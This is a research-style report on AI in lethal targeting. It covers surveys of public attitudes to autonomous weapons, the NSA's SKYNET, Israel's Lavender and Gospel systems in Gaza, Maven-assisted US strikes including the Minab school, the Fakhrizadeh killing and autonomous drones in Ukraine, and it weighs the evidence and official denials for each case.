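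CNAS put the same questions to 656 people it had recruited as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the military. Their answers leaned the same way, although the gap over sending aircraft was smaller. In a sample of 263 Indians, only the gap over sending aircraft was statistically significant. CNAS suggests that Indians may be used to such incidents because of the long dispute over Kashmir. Across the survey, people with military service were more willing than others to retaliate for a lost drone. This fits poorly with how calmly Lin-Greenberg's drone teams reacted.

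This kind of restraint offers little protection against targeted killing. Both studies were about how a state reacts when it loses a machine. A drone strike may kill a state's citizen or official, and nothing in these results suggests that the state would show the same restraint.

### Letting the machine choose

An operator still fires a drone's missiles, so these studies provide little evidence about letting a machine choose the target. The public dislikes that idea in the abstract. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported a 2018 survey of 18,795 people, of whom 22% supported using such weapons in war.

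Opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people hear about their advantages. In a 2015 American experiment reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 41% of respondents supported autonomous weapons that served an offensive purpose and worked no better than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better. It also rose when respondents learned that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

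Accuracy seems to matter a great deal to public support for autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* described a UN-mandated operation against insurgents to 999 Americans and asked whether the commander should use a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. Respondents were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but their preferences shifted quickly and significantly towards it when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility for mistakes didn't reduce the aversion. The experiment found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drives opposition. Heyns's objection in principle may therefore not stop much of the public from supporting autonomous weapons that work well.

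*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested public support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the kind of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The finding about the enemy makes it less likely that earlier experiments inflated support for the weapons by often using terrorists as the target.

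Like the Secretary of Defense experiment, these studies mainly show which weapons people will accept. They don't show that people would want more attacks. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, come closer to measuring the consequences for those who use force, because they measured blame. In three experiments on a representative American sample, they varied how much of the work a machine did instead of a human. Participants' trust in the system's reliability barely changed, but they blamed the military operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the system was more autonomous.

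If blame helps to restrain people from killing, autonomy appears to weaken that restraint for the operator. Where the blame goes matters more. If the public transfers it to the general or minister who sent the machine, the people who give the orders would have more reason to be careful. If it disappears, ordering a strike becomes less risky for everyone responsible for it.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the largest of these studies. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the results. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite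 images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The system was defensive, and an offensive one might have been rated lower. Among the lethal uses, people were most accepting of AI that identifies potential targets for future air strikes. A government could therefore avoid much of the public's unease by having a person approve each strike, even if that person does little checking.

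People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive of its military use, and those more comfortable with military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who worry about the risks of AI to be less supportive, but these people were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they didn't want rival countries to be the only ones with a dangerous technology. The survey wasn't an experiment, so it can't establish cause and effect. People who find a weapon appropriate also don't necessarily want to use it more often.

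### From opinions to strikes

American drone strikes in Pakistan are a rough test of how a government behaves when safe force is available. Walsh and Schulzke report that the United States carried out no more than four strikes a year before 2008, then about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010.

The CIA had armed its Predators by late 2001, so the government could kill people without risking its own personnel for years before it used drones heavily in Pakistan. Strikes increased after the rules changed in early 2008. Until then, operators had to locate a particular militant leader, but afterwards they could also attack groups of armed men who looked like militants. Walsh and Schulzke link the increase to falling public support for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which made a method without American casualties more attractive. The threshold argument would predict this, but a growing militant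 threat or better intelligence could have had the same effect.

By 2012 the number of US drone strikes in Pakistan had fallen to 48. Drone crews were in no more danger than before, so their safety can't explain the fall. Stricter US procedures, and criticism of civilian deaths inside Pakistan, seem to have made a considerable difference.

We can't learn much from the experiments about how leaders think, because Lin-Greenberg's players were the kind of people who draft plans for commanders, and CNAS's experts mostly watch such decisions from outside. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that American presidents and national security officials, like the public, are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. But leaders who are more willing to send a drone on a mission could still order the same number of missions.

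The choice of countries is another weakness. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) point out in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* that research on attitudes to drone strikes has focused mainly on the United States. Their own experiments took place in Italy, Poland and Germany, which are also democracies. The Prague and nine-country studies included China, where some people may be cautious about criticising the armed forces to a pollster, but even there the questions were about military enemies rather than dissidents.

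None of these researchers asked anyone to judge a government that uses drones or AI against its own people, or that kills a journalist who has fled abroad, so the results may not carry over to those cases. Someone reading about a crackdown might know the protesters or agree with them, unlike an American reading about an al-Qaeda camp in Yemen. And a ruler who doesn't need votes may worry less about what the public thinks of a shooting than about whether the police will carry it out. To test that, researchers would have to question police officers and soldiers in repressive states, and few such governments would let them.

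## How does software turn surveillance data into a list of people to kill?

Even with weapons that keep its soldiers safe, a government needs to know whom to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until early 2023, said in an interview that they had at times produced only 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but that in the war of May 2021 a machine using AI produced 100 in a day. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's investigation of how Israel chose what to bomb later in 2023, quotes the interview. By saving so much labour, such software could make governments more willing to use force, even if their weapons stay the same.

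### From phone records to a name

Public descriptions of these systems share several steps. An intelligence service first collects data on a whole population, largely phone records that show who calls whom and which masts each phone connects to as its owner moves around. It may add social media posts, intercepted messages and drone footage. It then gives the software examples of people it already believes to be members of an armed group. The software looks for features that distinguish these people from everyone else, and scores the rest of the population by how closely they match. Somebody chooses a cut-off, and the names of people who score above it go to an officer for approval.

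The features don't have to be suspicious in themselves. Yossi Sariel, commander of the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a "target machine" of this kind in a 2021 book. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists features that could count against a person in Sariel's scheme, including being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. People in a war zone lose phones and flee their homes, so a bombing campaign could raise a civilian's score.

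An intelligence service usually has a list of suspected members but no comparable list of people it has cleared, so the software has to treat everyone else as unknown. Computer scientists call training on such data positive unlabelled learning, and Human Rights Watch believes that Israel's systems use it. Errors are hard to count without a list of cleared people, because an unexpected name may be either a mistake or a member the service had not identified.

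### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose that 20,000 of a country's 1,000,000 adults belong to an armed group, and that a system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It lists 18,000 members and 9,800 of the 980,000 non-members, so 35% of the 27,800 people on the list are false positives. Both 1% and 35% are correct error rates, and an official who has to defend the system will probably quote 1%.

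The list is so inaccurate mainly because members are rare. If the group had only 2,000 members, the same system would list 11,780 people, and 85% of them wouldn't belong to the group. A small underground group is much harder to find this way than a large army.

Now suppose commanders want more targets and choose a looser cut-off, which correctly flags 95% of the 20,000 members but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else.

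| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Members on the list | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Other people on the list | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Total | 27,800 | 48,400 |
| Share who are false positives | 35% | 61% |

The looser cut-off adds 1,000 members and 19,600 other people to the list, or nearly 20 others for each extra member. An engineer can estimate these numbers but can't tell from the data which cut-off is right, because that depends on how many other people the government is willing to put at risk for each extra member. The loose cut-off may be sensible if officers only use the list to decide whose file to read next, but if they bomb everyone on it, the person who picked the cut-off has decided whom to risk killing, even if it looked like a technical setting.

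### SKYNET

An early example of such scoring is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Edward Snowden leaked slides about it from June 2012, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts started with seven phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for others with similar travel and calling patterns among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They measured these patterns using 80 features.

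To test the software, the analysts hid one of the seven phones, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could distinguish the hidden phone from 100,000 random ones. They repeated this for each phone. The best version found half of the courier phones while wrongly flagging 0.18% of the others. When the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the share of phones wrongly flagged fell to 0.008%.

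At a rate of 0.18%, the system would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the 55 million phones, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag about 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, which seems high, the list at the lower rate would still contain almost nine wrong phones for every right one.

The rates are unreliable because with only seven phones, finding one more or one fewer changes the share found by 14 percentage points, and because the analysts assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people. The data scientist Patrick Ball called the methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the NSA trained the software, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Still, the software did better than chance, since the NSA was already monitoring 21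 of the 500 highest-scoring phones and chance would have produced fewer than one.

The highest-scoring phone that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda may well travel and make calls much as a courier does. The slides labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). The label probably didn't come from SKYNET, because Zaidan already had a number on a terrorism watch list. But the analysts presented the match as a success. If the watch list was wrong about him, the software's match seemed to confirm the mistake.

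The slides don't show that anybody used these scores to decide whom to bomb. The analysts called their results preliminary, and they were looking for couriers, who are often more useful alive. The CIA found bin Laden partly by tracking one through his phone calls. The title of Privacy International's page therefore goes well beyond the leaked evidence. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, did say in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people say. His statement confirms that phone data contributed to strikes, but it doesn't connect any particular strike to SKYNET.

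### Three systems in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. On 2 November its military announced that it was using a system called the Gospel to produce targets "at a fast pace". +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call then interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, one of whom called the result a "mass assassination factory".

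In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described two more systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, in an article that AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to choose people to kill.

The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, Lavender marks people as targets, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a marked person's phone reaches a particular place, often the family home. A human still approves each attack, so none of these systems is an autonomous weapon.

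According to the officers, Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. It was trained on the records of known members of Hamas and a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A source who had worked with the team that trained it complained that the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. Including these rescue workers made the software more likely to mark other rescue workers. The officers said it sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, men with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

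An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. This is more than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members Israel believed were in Gaza, although the list also covered Islamic Jihad. The number depended on the cut-off and on how the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, B. said, Lavender marked "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The 37,000 were potential targets, and the military has not disclosed how many of them it attacked.

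### Twenty seconds

At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and judged that it was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. From then on, officers could adopt its names without finding out why the system had flagged them.

An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000. The real number may well have been higher, because false positives make up a larger share of a list when the cut-off falls, and B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. A check at one cut-off can't establish the error rate at another. "Affiliation with Hamas" is also a vague standard, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed many people who were not fighters. One of the officers asked whether someone who takes no salary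 but helps Hamas with "all sorts of things" is an operative.

For suspected junior militants, the only identity check the sources described was whether the person was male, since the armed groups had no women. This check could catch a mistake only if the machine had picked a woman. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, often just listening to the voice, and got through dozens a day. The procedure B. described required nothing more, so these brief checks were not a case of an overworked officer skipping steps because of automation bias.

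B. nevertheless defended the system. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. "And that made it easier." Lack of emotion is an argument for using such software, because a grieving analyst may see enemies everywhere, but the ease B. described is close to what critics worry about.

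The army also made errors in locating people. Where's Daddy? follows a phone, and B. said that a target had sometimes given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army then bombed whoever had the phone at home with his family. Human Rights Watch argues that neither phone-mast records nor a handset's GPS data are accurate enough by themselves for a strike on a particular person. The officers said that bombs had several times destroyed a house while the target was somewhere else, because nobody had checked in real time that he was there.

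### How many civilians per target?

According to the sources, the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks it permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. For a battalion or brigade commander, it approved more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. The limits changed over time, and one officer told the Guardian that the limit for a junior militant was once as low as five.

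The Israeli military had been more cautious at times. In 2002 an Israeli bomb killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, causing an uproar in Israel and abroad. According to +972 Magazine, partly because of that precedent, the air force used a much smaller bomb the following year on a meeting of senior Hamas officials, who escaped.

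The officers said that in the 2023 war the army preferred unguided bombs for junior operatives because it was short of precision weapons and didn't want to waste them on unimportant people. These bombs can bring down a whole building. Precision weapons reduce civilian deaths only when the attacker considers the target important enough to use them.

A limit of 15 civilians also has little meaning unless the army can count the people inside. Abraham's sources said the software that estimated the number of non-combatants in each household was inaccurate. The military separately tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza, and officers told reporters that these estimates influenced which weapons they used where. But Israel had cut the power lines and fuel was running out, so many people couldn't charge their phones, and an occupied block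 could look empty. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the code of the military's evacuation website that appeared to come from this kind of system. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

### What the military denies

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said AI tools only assist officers, and an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. The military also says the Gospel has helped identify enemy fighters while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to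 find targets in Gaza* (2023).

There is strong evidence that a scoring system exists. In a lecture in February 2023, months before the war, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described software that compares people with known militants and ranks them by resemblance. The officer said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021, and that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. It also confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but couldn't establish the technical details or document when and where the army had used any of these systems. Intelligence veterans interviewed for the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* confirmed that the army had used all three widely. Microsoft has since withdrawn services from Unit 8200 over the unit's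 mass surveillance of phone calls.

How officers used the scores is less certain, because the evidence is mostly anonymous testimony. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the two accounts are largely compatible, because the military describes what the software was for and how approval should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. The military's statement didn't explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that the software is only a preliminary step, and that senior intelligence officers and lawyers then examine its suggestions in a "target room". Mimran says that these reviewers sometimes send targets back.

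Elliott doubts that they could have done this carefully at first. The air force said it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty to review them at any time, which works out at about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. That isn't much for a decision to bomb a building, though the army had presumably prepared some of the files before the war.

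Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to the article that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target, and that such review is often impossible in a large war. Cox also warned against accepting media accounts built on unnamed sources, and added that one could reasonably conclude instead that the Israeli military cares deeply about the law and used technology to improve its targeting, which can reduce the danger to civilians. The warning about sources is fair, since officers who took part in a deadly campaign may prefer to blame a machine or their superiors. But B. and some of the others were defending the practices they described, so their accounts are harder to dismiss as an attempt to discredit the army.

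### Did AI cause the expansion?

In the first 35 days of the war, Israel attacked about three times as many targets per day as in its earlier wars in Gaza. The daily rates below are the totals +972 Magazine collected, divided by the length of each operation.

| Operation | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
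| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army was already using AI to generate targets in 2021, before the jump, and the rate that year was unremarkable. This suggests that having the software wasn't enough to multiply the number of attacks, but the comparison isn't conclusive because that year's war was short and the systems were new.

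The order of events in 2023 also suggests that commanders' decisions drove the bombing. On 9 October the military's spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force hit its first 3,600 targets more than a week before the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's names automatically, so automatic adoption can't explain the initial pace, although the Gospel may have contributed to it. According to the officers, the army first decided that it could kill any member of Hamas's military wing at home, regardless of rank, and then turned to automation because its analysts couldn't find so many people by hand. The military had also bombed family homes in the 2014 war, when such attacks killed 606 Palestinians, about a quarter of the civilian deaths.

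Some units loosened their standards, apparently not because of software. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David had volunteered for a unit that only watched people, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations. When the war began, its commander turned it into a targeting unit and passed lists of these people to the air force. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," David said.

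All this makes it unlikely that AI was the main reason Israel became more willing to kill, but it probably made the new policy feasible. Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after about three weeks of bombing in 2014, and after ten days in 2021. The shortage didn't necessarily stop the bombing, but it left commanders with fewer uses for their aircraft. An order to kill tens of thousands of junior militants would also have little effect if nobody knew who they were, and B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war.

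Without Lavender, the army might have killed fewer people, or it might have bombed something else. In the first days of the war it had already hit more than 1,000 "power targets", mostly tower blocks and public buildings. The intelligence sources said it destroyed them largely to get civilians to put pressure on Hamas. One officer Abraham interviewed considered the junior militants Lavender marked more ethical targets than these buildings.

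AI may have made the most distinctive difference when commanders demanded more names. "We were constantly being pressured," B. said, and superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. An analyst working by hand can also relax the standard of proof, but still has to find each person and put together a file. With a scoring system, lowering the cut-off adds thousands of names, most of them with weaker evidence than those already on the list. Officers had previously discussed individual targets with several colleagues and obtained a legal adviser's signature, according to testimony in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Those steps had made it slower to act on a looser standard.

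One anonymous officer, B., says that the Israeli military lowered the cut-off whenever the air force ran short of targets. If that is true, the demand for strikes determined how much evidence the army needed to kill someone. The military could largely settle whether this happened by publishing the cut-off it set each day and the number of strikes that followed.

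## Where else has AI been used in killing, and what is known about it?

The public knows about Lavender mainly because six Israeli officers talked to a reporter. In most other killings that involved AI, nobody that close to the software has described what it did, so outsiders have had to reconstruct what happened from official interviews, leaks and wreckage.

### A gun with nobody behind it

On 27 November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's military nuclear programme, in a town east of Tehran. The fullest account, a New York Times investigation from September 2021, drew on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials and attributed the killing to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. According to a summary by The Media Line, the assassin was more than 1,000 miles away, looking at a computer screen, and the entire hit squad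 had already left Iran.

The AI had a narrow role. Viner (2021), in *Fakhrizadeh reportedly killed by Israeli robot*, reports that software made up for the delay in controlling the gun by satellite. Sending pictures from the gun's cameras to the shooter and commands back took about 1.6 seconds in all, during which a car moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 13 metres.

The gun fired 15 bullets in less than a minute, and none hit Fakhrizadeh's wife, who was sitting inches away. Iran Times (2021) reports that Iranian investigators attributed this to facial recognition. They seem to have inferred its use from the accuracy of the shooting, which good aim would explain just as well.

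People chose the victim, placed the gun and fired it, so the gun was not an autonomous weapon. It wasn't an AI targeting system either, because the software didn't propose anyone to kill. It was more like a remotely piloted drone on the ground. The killing is still the nearest recorded case to an AI-assisted assassination, since without the software the shooter would probably have had to be much closer to the scene.

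Firing the gun remotely reduced the risk to the Mossad's agents, because the Iranians could have seized the weapon but not the person firing it. The Mossad had planned to kill Fakhrizadeh in Tehran in 2009 but called the operation off at the last moment because the plot "had been compromised", according to Israel Hayom (2021). It gave up when its agents were in danger and went ahead when they were safe, as the threshold argument predicts.

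One case is weak evidence, though. Attackers had killed several other Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010 with car bombs and ordinary guns. Iran blames Israel for those deaths too, so Israel was apparently willing to kill without a robot. The robot didn't remove all the danger either, because somebody had to smuggle the gun into Iran in pieces and set it up.

The gun was less useful for deniability. The attackers meant to destroy it so that the Iranians couldn't work out what had happened, but the explosion left it largely intact. Iran had no gunman to interrogate or put on trial, but it still blamed Israel, which had wanted the man dead for years. A robot that hides who pulled the trigger would give more deniability to a government with a less obvious motive.

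Israel had not commented by the time the investigation appeared. Iran's Foreign Ministry mocked its "Hollywood-style trappings" and said that Iranian intelligence already knew the details. But the Revolutionary Guards had also concluded that the weapon was a remote-controlled gun with AI. The weapon's existence is fairly credible because two hostile sides described the same kind of weapon. The finer details are less certain, because Israeli officials gain from frightening other scientists, and Iranian officials may prefer to blame a futuristic weapon rather than careless bodyguards.

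### A student in Iraq

In January 2024 a drone attack killed three American service members at a base in Jordan. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias, and on 2 February it bombed more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI had helped narrow down the targets. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) called her statement the strongest known confirmation that the US military had used AI to identify targets it then hit.

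The algorithms came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to speed up its adoption of AI. They search satellite images and other footage for objects such as rocket launchers. In Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Moore said that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them or fire at them, and that a human checked every step. CENTCOM had also tried software that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon, and found that it "frequently fell short" of humans.

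One strike that night hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified the remains, which the family took two days to gather. The Pentagon admitted in a 2025 review that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified al-Rawi as the victim. The US Air Force's chief of staff had sent the family a condolence letter without describing the strike or saying whether anyone would be held accountable. Anmar says the family received no compensation from the US military.

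Based on Moore's interview and the Pentagon's admission, al-Rawi seems to be the first civilian whom any military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike. CENTCOM disputes the connection, but not consistently. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

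The two statements are consistent only if "no indication" means that nobody found a record of AI use, perhaps because nobody kept one. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says the assessors have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Such an investigation would find no sign of AI even if the software had contributed.

Some later accounts left out this uncertainty. Prospect wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" the use of AI targeting in the strike, although Airwars put a question mark in its headline. Even if Maven flagged the car, it may have done so correctly. Al-Rawi could have died because he was standing near a real militia vehicle, in which case the mistake was failing to see him or misjudging the blast. A false identification is also possible, since Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert like that of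 western Iraq.

Al-Rawi was probably not the first civilian to die after Maven found a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

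The evidence of AI's role is better here than in al-Rawi's case, because Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven reports that the software spotted the vehicle. It apparently did so correctly, and a person then treated the men inside as a threat. The number of strikes that Maven has aided is secret, so nobody outside the government can say how common such cases are.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* reports that a coalition of more than 200 civil society groups and advocates said AI tools had enabled strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. That is about 42 targets an hour, compared with the 36 an hour that Israel's air force reported at the start of the Gaza war.

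The number is believable, but the claim that AI made it possible is mostly inference. Craig Jones, an academic, told Fortune (2026) that such strikes would otherwise have been "impossible, or almost impossible", based on their speed and volume. The first two days are a poor test of this claim because the United States had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades, and a military with enough missiles can get through a prepared list quickly. Software should make more difference later, once the list runs out and commanders need new targets.

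Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of CENTCOM, confirmed that the US military used advanced AI to process large amounts of data in the campaign, and said that humans made the final decisions on targets (The Independent, *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*, 2026). The main program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, brings satellite images, radar and intelligence reports together on one screen. It can suggest targets, rank them and help to choose the munitions (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for Maven.

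AI may save an enormous amount of labour in targeting. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency responsible for Maven, said that a team of 20 using these tools had outperformed the 2,000 people who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars. Whitworth was praising his own agency's programme, and may not have counted the people who had gathered the intelligence beforehand. During the war, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment said that key details were still hidden from the public, including which decisions the military was automating and how well the AI performed.

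#### Khamenei and Larijani

Israel used airstrikes for the targeted killings of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in Tehran on the first day of the war, and of Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, on 17 March.

Israel already knew who Khamenei was, so if AI helped, it was more likely in finding out where he would be. Albergotti writes that the US military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, and gives the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 as an example. Neither Israel nor the United States has disclosed what AI contributed to finding the two Iranians. Informants and intercepted calls could have been enough, as they were for many assassinations before such software existed.

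#### The school in Minab

Also on the first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Many people immediately suspected that AI had mistaken the school for a military site.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. The school was inside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound that had probably been on CENTCOM's list for years. Analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database, and they had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the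 school.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that software had played a larger part, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the Maven Smart System recommended it for attack on the first day, and some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported in July that the Pentagon had cut key civilian protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up their work.

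These accounts are compatible, because people left a wrong label in a database and software passed it on as a recommendation. Lavender's reported mistakes were different, because the software itself wrongly classified people as militants. A planner using the same database without Maven might also have bombed the school. But Maven cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes, and with more time somebody might have noticed the playground.

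The Pentagon could say which of these failures mattered most. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not published the findings by late October. By September the United States had not officially accepted responsibility, but CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new software could work well if it checks old records against fresh images, but it will do little good if it draws on the same faulty database.

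### Drones that choose in Ukraine

In all these cases, a person reportedly chose or approved the target. But in 2024, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two Russian soldiers whom no human had selected as targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that people chose the area and AI identified the targets within it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people.

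Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells drones, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites no confirmation from either army. As Kokhanovskyy describes it, the swarm sounds rather like an artillery barrage, which also kills people whom nobody has looked at individually. But the swarm's software picks out targets within the area, so its designers decide in advance what counts as a target.

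In July 2026 a Russian drone resembling a small model aeroplane killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

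The physical evidence is stronger than for Bakhmut, because investigators could examine what was left of the drone, but it doesn't settle whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that the operators selected a category of target, which implies that the software had to recognise the tanks for itself. If they had given it the position of one particular petrol station, the drone would be closer to a cruise missile that finds its own way. In either case, the three people who died were killed by a crash and weren't chosen by the software.

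Both incidents happened during a full-scale war, so they are weak evidence of whether autonomy makes governments quicker to start killing. Drones that need no radio link are useful in that war because each side jams the other's signals.

### The cases compared

Only Fakhrizadeh, Khamenei and Larijani died in targeted killings. The others died in combat or in attacks on vehicles, buildings or fuel tanks, though those attacks were not necessarily lawful. There is no public record of a government sending an autonomous weapon to find and kill a particular person. None of these cases involved a government killing one of its own critics.

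| Case | Kind of killing | What the software did | What people decided | Evidence, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
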